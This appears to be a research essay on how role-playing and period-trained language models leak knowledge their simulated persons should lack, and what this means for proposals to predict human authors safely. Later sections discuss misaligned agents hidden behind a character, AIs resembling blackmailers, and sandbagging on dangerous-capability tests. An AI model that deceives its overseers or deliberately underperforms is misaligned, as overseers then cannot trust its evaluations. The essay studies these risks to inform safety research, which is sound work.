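Teachers in training can practise on simulated children, which are useful only if they make the mistakes real children make. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5. Each pupil's profile set out what the child knew, how they reasoned and which misconceptions they should keep. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would get 35 for 52 − 27.

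The most common problem was that the simulated pupils used knowledge or methods beyond their profiles. This accounted for 67% of the violations in a subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. Another 8% to 12% involved pupils who recognised their own misconceptions or learned from the conversation when they weren't supposed to. Xu and colleagues chose only conversations with at least one violation, so these figures show how common each kind of violation was relative to the others, but not how often simulated pupils commit violations in general.

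They then took cases in which a simulated pupil had shown more ability than its profile allowed, and asked the teachers' questions again. The table gives the percentage of new replies that broke the profile. These replies came from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had originally played the pupils.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
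| The earlier conversation as part of its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A newly generated version of the conversation | 70.0% | 33.3% |

A test that asks isolated questions could therefore miss many failures. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected questions that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which also makes it hard to compare that model fairly with the others. The more capable models tended to stay in character better, but more reasoning didn't help consistently. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on isolated questions but more often in conversations.

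*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) also describes models that performed well on tasks despite instructions to simulate students' difficulties. Teachers who tutored simulated students complained that the students' language was uniformly sophisticated. According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers also found the simulated students too attentive, and inconsistent from one turn to the next. The paper reports that simulated students differed from real ones in how many problems they solved and what kinds of errors they made.

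A simulated student can make as many mistakes as a novice and still not behave like one. *BEAGLE* (2026) points out that beginners often repeat an error because they can't tell what caused it. An ordinary language model playing a novice repeated the same type of error in only 7.8% of runs, because it quickly diagnosed and fixed its mistakes. The *BEAGLE* system, which was designed to enforce a learner's limits, repeated the same type of error in 86.2% of runs. The higher rate is not necessarily more realistic, because the range the study treats as realistic comes from other simulations, not from real students.

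Researchers can make a model's simulated errors more realistic by telling it which ones to make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4's programming errors were implausible until it received descriptions of common student errors and how often they occur. But the model is then following an expert's account of what novices do, and it could presumably fix each error if asked.

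*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" expert methods, so they continue to shape its reasoning when it plays a novice. This is a problem for educational software that has real students learn a subject by explaining it to a simulated beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the beginner is too competent, the students may stop explaining and just accept its answers.

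The chess models with rating ceilings improved on their sources by combining what many weak players did. The simulated pupils, however, come from assistants that could already do the arithmetic, and the prompt didn't stop them from using that ability. Removing expert work from the training data would address the pupils' problem, but it wouldn't stop a model from outperforming the people whose work remained.

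### Many attempts

Users rarely have to accept a model's first answer, and a rare success becomes likely over many attempts. Suppose again that 2% of doctors in 1890 would calculate how many patients a fair test of Koch's remedy needs, and that a model simulating them includes the calculation in 2% of its letters. If the letters are independent, the chance that at least one includes the calculation is 18% for ten letters and 87% for 100. A user who generates 100 letters and keeps the best will therefore usually have one that only an unusually able doctor would have written.

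A low temperature would probably have the opposite effect, because the most likely letter doesn't contain the calculation. Lowering the temperature helps when the right answer is already the most common one, while selection can find a right answer that is rare. But selection needs someone or something that can recognise a good answer. A poor judge will pick letters that only sound clever, and a larger pool can contain bad letters that are more persuasive.

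The judge can also reintroduce knowledge the model was supposed to lack. Suppose a model with no information from after 1890 produces 100 different opinions about the remedy. If a present-day reader chooses the one that turned out to be right, the chosen opinion will reflect the reader's hindsight.

Selection is more powerful when it happens at every step. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a person has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The person's chance of solving it in one attempt is one in ten billion. A model might be no better than the person at any step, but be able to try each one up to 50 times, with a reliable checker to confirm when it is right. The model then gets past each step with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, and solves the problem about 95% of the time.

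Allie's search is an example of step-by-step selection. It simulated about 50 continuations per move on average, with more in positions where a person would think longer. With this search, Allie went from being far weaker than its strongest opponents to slightly stronger. The search relied on Allie's own estimate of who was winning, without an outside checker. A reliable estimate is harder to get in many kinds of research, so selection may help less there than in chess.

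### Which humans set the limit

These experiments give little support to the idea that a model can do no better than the person it simulates. Models exceeded the person's ability without using any later fact, by averaging out errors or by drawing on skills the person lacked. Selecting among outputs can also exceed that ability, even when no single output is better than the person's. A model's failure to reach the person's level is not a dependable limit either, since search or a better model can remove the weakness.

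The evidence fits a limit set by the abilities of a large group of people better than one set by a single person's ability. A hundred doctors could each write a letter and have an editor pick the best, and a large organisation could make 500 attempts at the steps of a problem. Voting and selection mostly give a model the abilities of such a group, much faster and at lower cost. None of the chess models that learned only from people is known to have played better than the best humans. But chess models with a few hundred million parameters are weak evidence about much larger models, especially those also trained with reinforcement learning to have skills that people may not have.

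Hubinger and colleagues' "max human" level includes what a group of highly capable people could do in several years, so most of the excess over the simulated person's ability in these experiments falls within it. Repeated selection over a long project is much less likely to stay within that level, because it could involve more attempts than any real group could make.

Testing whether a simulated person's ability limits the model would require measuring the model's best performance instead of its average. Researchers could give the model problems that real people of that ability almost never solve, then vary the temperature, allow many attempts and ask it to try harder. A success rate that stayed near zero throughout would be much better evidence of an upper limit than a score that matched real people's on an ordinary test.

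## Removing the knowledge instead of asking the model to act without it

A model told to ignore a fact can still use it. The alternative is to withhold the fact, which is easiest when it appears only in the prompt.

### Filtering the prompt

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* tests this on scenes like those in which characters repeated speech they couldn't hear. Zhang had a program rewrite each scene as the character would have experienced it, keeping every event the character could perceive and replacing the others with what the character could still observe of them, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across 11 open-weight models, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero. In the four models that also chose where to search, the hidden fact no longer affected the choice, so the rewriting stopped implicit leakage too.

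The zero is almost guaranteed, because twin scenes differ only in the hidden fact. Once the program removes that fact, both scenes should produce the same prompt, and a model that doesn't sample at random will give the same reply to both. Characters also used permitted facts slightly more often than before, by 0.6 points. This result is more informative, because a filter could easily have removed permitted facts too.

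Cruder filters also removed information the characters should have had. When Zhang deleted hidden events entirely, characters mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% for the rewritten scenes. When he asked six models to filter the scenes themselves, their characters became 41 percentage points less likely to use private messages they were allowed to read. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, replaced a Japanese sentence with "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese.

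Zhang's program relies on accurate records of what each character can perceive. A computer game keeps such records, but someone who pastes a long email thread into a prompt usually has none.

The method also can't remove what a model learned in training. A user can delete the German report of 1891 from a prompt, but the weights contain no such passage to delete, because training on medical histories adjusted the same weights that the model uses for everything else it writes about medicine.

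### Training only on old text

In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern language model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and can't forget the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They therefore train their model family, Ranke-4B, only on text available before a cutoff date. The family has 80 billion tokens of training text and includes versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

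Talkie-1930, the period-only model that did well on likelihood in the Chronologic benchmark, is larger. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court rulings (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The training data stops at 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913*, by Xiaoxi Luo and colleagues, describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model built from 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the model was trained on the whole collection more than twice.

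None of these models would work for the Buffalo doctor. Koch's remedy failed in 1891, so a model whose training text stops at 1913 or 1930 has seen the outcome, and a prompt dated December 1890 would again require it to ignore what it learned. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, has not seen the outcome, but its texts also predate Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882. A model for this letter would need training text that stops at the end of November 1890. A user who wants authors from many dates therefore needs many models or must accept a few years of hindsight.

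The lack of old text also limits how capable such models can be. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but on modern web text. The modern model did better on standard tests, although removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a large improvement on Talkie but far behind the models of 2026.

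Part of the gap arises because the usual software for turning images of old pages into text garbles many words. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts that the training text is meant to exclude.

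### How later facts get in

For journals and other series, the library catalogue dates in the Harvard data sometimes give the year the series began, so a filter for books published before 1914 lets in every later volume. Luo and colleagues discovered this when TypewriterLM described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. They traced the likely source to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that dates back to 1789.

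Even a correctly dated document can contain knowledge from after its date, because later editors add introductions and footnotes. A collection of letters from 1890 might include an editor's note that Koch's remedy proved worthless. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise documents with anachronistic phrases and removed what it flagged. An earlier, smaller Talkie had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the released version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

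The training data for Michael Hla's standard GPT-1900 model also included some text from after 1900, according to the model card for a later version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla then trained another base model only on earlier text.

A small amount of contamination could matter. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with invented news, a single report per question slightly improved a model's forecasts. Leaked text in a historical collection may be rarer than that, but it is likely to concern famous events, which are the ones users ask about.

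The selection of texts can leak information about later events even when every page has the right date. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from a workshop that historical models reflect which archives survived and which were digitised. Some of those decisions depended on what happened later. If libraries kept more copies of pamphlets by doctors whom history proved right, a model's training data would overrepresent those doctors' views. A filter for anachronistic words would not detect this, because each pamphlet is authentic.

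### Testing for later facts

In one test, Levine and colleagues measured how improbable Talkie found nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature. The descriptions were more surprising to the model for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This is good evidence that Talkie's training text is mostly old. It doesn't rule out leaks of later text, because a model could recognise a few dozen later events without much effect on the average.

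Luo and colleagues therefore also asked period-only models directly about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. The table shows how often a model added something correct that wasn't in the question, as judged by a Gemini model.

| Model | Training text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
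| Talkie-1930, original | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, original | 1913 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, trained to follow instructions | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, trained to follow instructions | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low recall rates in the last column are weak evidence that the training text doesn't cover later events, because four of the five models also failed to recall most events from their own period, and the other missed nearly half. Talkie recalled 53.3% of the earlier events, nearly all of which its training text presumably covers. If it recalls later events at the same rate when the text covers them, then its 0.9% recall implies that the text covers roughly 0.9/0.533, or 1.7%, of them. The true share could be higher, since a fact that appears once is harder to recall than one that appears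 in a thousand books. It could also be lower, because a model can guess some details from the description. When the answer also had to give the correct year, Talkie recalled none of the later events.

The two Talkie rows also show that a test can miss knowledge when a model is poor at answering questions. Instruction training raised recall of earlier events sixfold and recall of later events threefold. The increase for later events is about six events out of 1,025, so it may be partly chance.

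These are all tests for explicit leakage. Researchers could look for implicit leakage by training two models in the same way, with cutoffs on either side of an event, and comparing their opinions on matters the event would affect. The versions of Ranke-4B would suit such a test if researchers could separate the effect of the event from the effect of several more years of ordinary text.

### Instruction training by modern models

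A model that only predicts old text is awkward to use, because it may answer a question with another question or continue it as if it were a page from a novel. Developers usually fix this by training the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Nobody wrote such examples in 1913, and modern ones would introduce modern ideas.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats a fact from after the model's cutoff as leaked if it appears in either the original training text or the instruction examples, so both have to stop at the cutoff. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 1999, its filter removes conversations that need later knowledge, as well as those about subjects that already existed but became important only after 1999. Removing the second kind is sensible, because examples that dwelt on a company that was obscure in 1999 would suggest that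 it later became important.

Talkie's developers took their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as cookbooks, etiquette manuals and guides to letter writing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the model's answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from an AI inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this feedback, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. They hope period models can eventually do the judging.

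Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing a response to use only words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of common words such as "the" and "thou". Any number in the response also had to appear in the passage. They built the model's vocabulary of word pieces from the old text too, since a modern vocabulary would include pieces for modern terms. The strictness seems to have done little harm. In a comparison judged by a modern model, the better of their two versions won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which had learned from freely written modern responses.

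A modern model still had some influence on TypewriterLM. Claude wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 responses, which people then checked for later knowledge, and an AI judge chose which examples to keep. A judge trained on later medical knowledge might select passages that sound sensible today, and those passages would still pass the test for period vocabulary.

### Attempts to rediscover later science

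Training a model only on text from before a certain date makes it possible to test whether it can go beyond what people knew then. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Hla tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a news report from China's Science and Technology Daily, he described physical effects to the model that nineteenth-century theory couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. Most attempts failed, with the model writing plausible sentences in the language of old physics books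 without connecting the phenomena.

Hindsight can influence the experiment even if the training data contains no later documents. Hla knew that the photoelectric effect would turn out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1899 had to choose among many unexplained results. Hla's prompt also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell acceleration from gravity, which is arguably the hardest step towards general relativity. And only a modern reader could notice that one of the model's many answers resembles light quanta.

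*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers a way to think about this selection by defining a discovery as a statement that is true and absent from the training text. Such statements lie on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. A model that proposes conjectures from this frontier will also produce false ones, and the paper derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to errors. As an invented example, suppose one plausible conjecture in 50 is true and the model can't tell which. It will then produce, on average, 49 false conjectures for each discovery. Someone who already knows the answer can pick out the discovery, but a scientist of the time would have had to test up to 50 ideas.

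Some researchers doubt that language models can make such discoveries at all. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He argues that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's premises but is structurally incapable of proposing them. Einstein had little data pointing to the theory, so finding patterns in observations would not have been enough.

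An experiment that 张 reports gives this view some support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. But in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, although it also drew on existing ideas from the literature. "Structurally incapable" therefore looks too strong, at least for mathematics. Choosing which question to ask may still be harder, and in this case Erdős had already chosen it.

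Hla's failures are weak evidence either way. His model has about 3 billion parameters and recalled few events from its own century, so it would probably have struggled with any difficult physics. A success would also be hard to interpret unless researchers could show that the training text contained no later physics.

### Removing one subject

Developers can remove a single subject from the training data instead of giving up all recent text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little or no performance on unrelated tasks. Their ignorance was fairly durable, withstanding further training on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject, much more than earlier methods could resist. But the models could still use the information when it appeared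 in the prompt. Developers therefore need to filter the prompt as well, especially if the model can search the web.

Unlearning takes less compute, because it tries to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it, but the removal tends to be less durable. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took models that had gone through a leading unlearning method and trained them on ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. This restored most of the knowledge the method had supposedly removed. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the subject again, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

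A model may also infer a missing fact from the data that remains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a model on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example had named it.

This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to remove the failure of Koch's remedy from modern training data. Suppose a filter deleted every document written after 1890 that mentions the remedy. The remaining text would still describe sanatoriums full of tuberculosis patients in the 1920s, and the excitement in the 1940s over streptomycin, the first effective drug against the disease. A model could infer from either that Koch's remedy had not worked. Removing every such clue would mean removing much of the history of medicine. Filtering by date is cruder but avoids this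 problem, because most clues to an event's outcome also appear after the event.

### Ignorance and reasoning

Suppose a developer solved all these problems. Let D be the old training text, x the prompt, E the later events and y the model's output. If nobody used knowledge of E to choose D or x, or to train the model or select its output, then

P(y | D, x, E) = P(y | D, x)

Once the old text and the prompt are fixed, later events don't affect what the model writes. This limits what the model can know, but less tightly than simulating an author would require, because D contains every journal in the collection and the Buffalo doctor had read only a few. The model could still have him cite an obscure paper from Vienna.

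The equation doesn't limit what the model can work out. A model that factors a huge number, as in Yudkowsky's example, satisfies it because the factors depend only on the number. Similarly, a sufficiently capable model trained only on text up to 1890 could use Flint's figures to design a proper trial of Koch's remedy.

Talkie already shows a modest version of this. Levine and colleagues gave versions of the model example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoding function by copying the original and changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were about this simple, and the modern twins did far better. But the vintage models slowly improved at writing Python as their size increased, even though no author in their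 training text could do this.

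## What the leakage means for the safety proposals

A simulated doctor of 1890 breaks the knowledge bound if the doctor's advice reflects events of 1891. Whether this also breaks a safety proposal depends on whether the proposal relied on the bound. Leakage is a serious problem for one version of predicting the past, which needs the model to leave out what it knows about later events. It is a smaller problem for proposals that need the model's work to stay within human ability, and it is often irrelevant to those that need the predicted author to be a human rather than a hostile AI.

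### Predicting a different past

Leakage does the most damage when developers train a model on all available text and a user then conditions it on a different past. Suppose the user conditions the model on a nuclear war in 2020 to get ten years of safety research from a world where nobody built powerful AI. The model has to set aside the real history of those years and work out what would have followed the war. Experiments that prompt a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date test a similar ability, and models often fail them.

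Even a little leakage could matter here. Suppose a model that followed the alternative history perfectly would give a 0.1% chance that powerful AI exists in the predicted world. In the real record it does exist. Suppose also that leakage moves the model's estimate a sixth of the way towards the real record, roughly the shift that forecasting experiments imply for models told to ignore later events. The estimate then becomes

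5/6 × 0.1% + 1/6 × 100% ≈ 17%

Suppose the user now asks for a result that humans would reach in 20% of worlds without powerful AI, and that a powerful AI would certainly reach. Without leakage, the chance that the result comes from a world with powerful AI is about 0.5%. With leakage, it is about 50%. Even if leakage moved the estimate only a hundredth of the way, the chance would be about 5%. The shift measured in forecasting may not apply to a detailed alternative history, which gives the model more information than an instruction to forget does. But the proposal works only if leakage is very small, and no experiment has shown that it is.

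Checking the predictions is also difficult, because nobody can observe the world in which the war happened. Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking whether predicted events unfold the way events usually do. Leakage could help a prediction pass this check, since real events do unfold that way. A more informative check would be to ask the model about details that the war should have changed, such as who won the 2022 World Cup or what a company's shares cost in 2023. If the answers often matched the real ones, the model would be drawing on the real record.

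Training only on text from before 2020 would avoid most of this problem, but the model would be weaker. Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing whatever contradicts the alternative history from the training data, but they warn that the model might then start predicting the filtering process. They are particularly interested in tools that could edit a model's understanding of the world directly, so that a researcher could specify that no other AIs exist. This would be more reliable than a prompt, which can only provide evidence that they don't.

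### Keeping work within human ability

Leaked facts can give a simulated researcher broader knowledge than any real person has. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 220 million words in five years. At that rate, it would take about 900 people to read the 260 billion tokens in Talkie-1930's training text, which is small by current standards. A large organisation could cover the same material, but no single member would know all of it. The model could connect two facts that, in the organisation, two people who never speak to each other might know separately.

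Leakage could make the model a better researcher than the person it simulates. It doesn't show that the model can reason better than a team of experts, which is the limit that matters to Hubinger and colleagues. A simulated researcher who knows too much is compatible with their aim, because they never wanted to restrict the model to people who exist. They prefer prediction to plain imitation partly because a predictor can produce work that no one in its training text could have done, if the prompt makes it likely that someone capable of it exists.

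However, some leaked facts are products of superhuman ability. Suppose an AI finds a short proof that no mathematician had found, and the proof enters the next model's training text. A user then asks that model to write as a mathematician from 2020, and it produces the proof. The model has only remembered the proof, but its output is beyond what any human had managed by 2020. As more published results come from AI systems, when the knowledge bound fails, the capability bound will more often fail too.

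Leakage also makes it harder to follow the advice to ask for no more than the model can do. A user who tests the model on problems with known solutions may be measuring its memory. If the model remembers half the solutions, it will look more capable than it is on open problems, and the user may then ask for too much.

Cognitive emulation has a related problem if its builders use language models as components. They can't rely on instructions to remove certain knowledge from a component, but they could still limit what the whole system does by testing each part and restricting how the parts interact. The experiments provide little evidence about the cautious imitator that Cohen and his colleagues designed, because it learns from a single person.

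### Predicting a human author

Hubinger and colleagues' main proposal depends on the model predicting a human rather than a malign AI. A leak is evidence against this only if it suggests that the model has inferred a different author. Even then, that author may be harmless, such as a modern novelist who writes as a doctor of 1890 and knows that Koch's remedy failed.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is predicting a real doctor of 1890, a 9% chance that it is predicting a modern human writer, and a 1% chance that it is predicting an AI. Suppose also that knowledge from after 1890 gets into 5% of letters when the model is predicting the doctor, and into 30% when it is predicting either of the others. After seeing one leak, the researcher should put the chances at 60% for the doctor, 36% for the modern writer and 4% for the AI. An AI author is now four times as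 likely as before, but a human author is still far more likely. More leaks wouldn't help distinguish the modern writer from the AI, since both know what happened to the remedy.

A letter without leaks isn't reassuring either, because a malign superintelligence posing as a doctor of 1890 would presumably get the dates right. A model predicting such an AI might therefore leak less than one predicting a careless novelist.

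Researchers could get better evidence by asking for both routine and brilliant letters, about both famous and obscure remedies. If the model switches to an AI author when a request is too hard for humans, leaks should become more common as requests get harder. If the model is still predicting a human but fails to exclude its own knowledge, leaks should depend more on how well known the later fact is than on how hard the request is.

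Researchers could also test whether a model is really predicting a human by varying its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AIs made them behave better. Researchers could ask models like these to write as human doctors. If the models are really predicting humans, stories about AIs shouldn't change how the doctors behave. Stories about treacherous AIs might also raise a model's estimate of how common treacherous people are, so the experiment would need comparison models trained on extra stories about treacherous humans.

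Researchers could also look for the source of the leaks inside the model. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a direction in a model's internal activity associated with its usual assistant character. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing the activity the opposite way seems to make the model "forget" that it is an AI assistant. If this also stopped a simulated doctor's leaks, the assistant character would be a likely source of them. If the leaks continued, it would be more likely that the model's own knowledge was being added to a human character.

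This direction alone can't identify an AI author, because it already exists before post-training, when it is associated with human roles such as therapist and coach. Marks and colleagues also mention internal features that are linked to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and are often active when a model talks to a user. If those features were active during a letter from 1890, that would be more specific evidence that the model was predicting an AI author.

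### Better models and pure predictors

The best models may hardly leak. In Zhang's test with speech that a character couldn't hear, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a leakage score of zero over 576 replies. If the replies were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. That would be low enough for a game, but perhaps not for a safety proposal that fails if the model draws even slightly on the real record.

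Model size alone doesn't explain the improvement either. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71 points for speech in an unknown language and 78 for unheard speech, about as badly as much smaller models. The improvement probably comes from how developers train the better proprietary models. It is clearest for explicit leakage, but the proposal to predict a different past is vulnerable to implicit leakage too.

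Most of the experiments used assistants, whereas the proposals concern models that only predict text, so the measured leakage rates may not hold for pure predictors. But this difference doesn't show that pure predictors would leak less. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable predictor has to model much of the world around an author, including events the author doesn't know about, because what people write depends on that world.

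Post-training might even help in one respect. The loss used in text prediction does little to discourage things nobody would say, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on human approval penalises them. This narrows the range of things the model says, which they think may be an advantage for predicting humans. Whether this training reduces leakage depends on what the people giving approval want. If they prefer the doctor whose advice turned out to be right, the model will be rewarded for using hindsight.

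### Whether a partial limit is enough

An imperfect safeguard can still be useful. If a harmful plan needs three separate leaks, and each happens independently 5% of the time, all three happen together only 0.0125% of the time. But leaks may well cluster in the same outputs, which would make the combination more likely. A user can also generate thousands of outputs and keep those with the most useful leaks.

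*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses similar reasoning in a proposal that doesn't depend on simulating humans. The system estimates the probability that an output would cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the output if that probability is too high. To carry out a harmful plan, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger on every set of queries that together make the plan possible, and its errors would have to be consistent with each other, perhaps across many users. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, because training doesn't select predictors for the consequences of their predictions.

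In this proposal, the predictor needs to be honest, and more knowledge should improve its estimates, so leakage would not be a failure. The difficulty is showing that training is indifferent to consequences and that the predictor's errors don't happen to favour the same harmful result. If this can be shown, occasional mistakes matter much less than for a model that must never use a certain fact.

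A partial limit on knowledge may also be enough for modest purposes. A teacher who wants students to debate a simulated doctor from 1890 can tolerate a few anachronisms. In the alternative history with a nuclear war, however, the user can accept less leakage as the requested research becomes more ambitious and improbable.

### Knowledge that would be useful

In many tests, a model gains nothing by using the forbidden fact, as when a character repeats that the glove is in the church. But when a model is asked for good research, forbidden knowledge may improve the result. If developers reward the model for better results, they also reward it for using that knowledge, as long as nobody notices. Passing a test in which the forbidden fact is useless is therefore weak evidence that a model will leave out useful knowledge.

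Forecasting is one of the few tests in which knowledge of later events clearly helps, and models often benefit from that knowledge without mentioning the events. Li and colleagues argue that cutoff instructions change a model's output but not its knowledge. A reader who checks only for forbidden facts would therefore overestimate the improvement.

Measuring implicit leakage instead would take a lot of data. Suppose half of real doctors in December 1890 advised patients not to travel to Berlin, and hindsight raises the figure among simulated doctors to 55%. Researchers would need about 800 simulated letters to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know the real figure. If they estimated it from 50 surviving letters, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, larger than the five-point effect.

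There would usually be even less to measure under the safety proposals. A user who asks for a solution to a research problem wants one good answer, and there may be no historical group to compare it with. Any assurance that depends on a reader checking the answer for signs of hindsight therefore fails. The problem is much less serious for a proposal that lets the simulated researcher know later facts.

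### Models that have become agents

The leading models of late 2026 are post-trained agents, so all these proposals depend on what post-training does. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways reinforcement learning could turn a predictor into something else. First, a model that predicts a helpful person already has some machinery for predicting how that person pursues goals. Training might discard the rest of the predictor and use this machinery to choose the model's own actions. Second, training might produce a model with a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward, if that combination is easier for the network to represent than a detailed description of the desired character.

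If post-training has produced an agent of this kind, the identity of the simulated author may not matter much. The agent could write as a doctor while pursuing a goal of its own. Whether the doctor knew too much about Koch's remedy would then be a minor concern. Changing the prompt to describe a more trustworthy author wouldn't make the agent trustworthy.

Evan Hubinger returned to this question in 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought experience had supported the earlier argument that training a model only to predict text produces a predictor, and he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this stage of training at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He was more worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where acquiring resources and power helps a model succeed. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophe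 from such training, and he still considered it the most concerning source of risk. He believed that developers had done little of it so far, and that lighter reinforcement learning mostly brought out characters the model could already predict.

Marks and colleagues are uncertain how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from such a character. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the character. In early 2026 they wrote that they had not noticed their character-based account becoming less accurate during 2025, despite a large increase in post-training. This is encouraging for reasoning about assistants as predicted characters. But the character is an AI, so predicting it still doesn't meet the requirement to predict only humans.

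Some of the assistant's tendencies also appear in text that isn't written as the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax. The model always changed the subject, although the text wasn't formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The effect was beneficial here, but it shows that users can't assume a post-trained model will write only what the simulated author would, even in an ordinary document.

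More capable models may also predict different kinds of AI. Hubinger's 2025 essay contrasts an AI character based on fiction with one based on the model's best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model will simulate the superintelligence character badly, so reinforcement learning will favour the fictional one. As the model improves, the superintelligence character becomes more useful and training may start to select it. If that character is misaligned, it could hide this much better than the blackmailing AIs that current models sometimes resemble. Leakage tests don't address this risk, because both characters can know everything the model knows.

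One response is to influence which AI the model predicts instead of trying to exclude AIs. Hubinger and colleagues considered conditioning on worlds where AIs are more likely to be aligned, but thought this would require a good idea of how to align them. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AIs to the training text, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this can help. This strategy doesn't depend on the knowledge bound or on the model predicting a human.

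Better control over leakage could even help models hide their abilities. A model that can write as an ignorant doctor without letting its own knowledge affect the doctor's decisions can also act less capable than it is. A misaligned agent could use the same skill to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers who train models to respect a knowledge bound should therefore check whether the training also strengthens this skill.

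### Theorems beyond human reach

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

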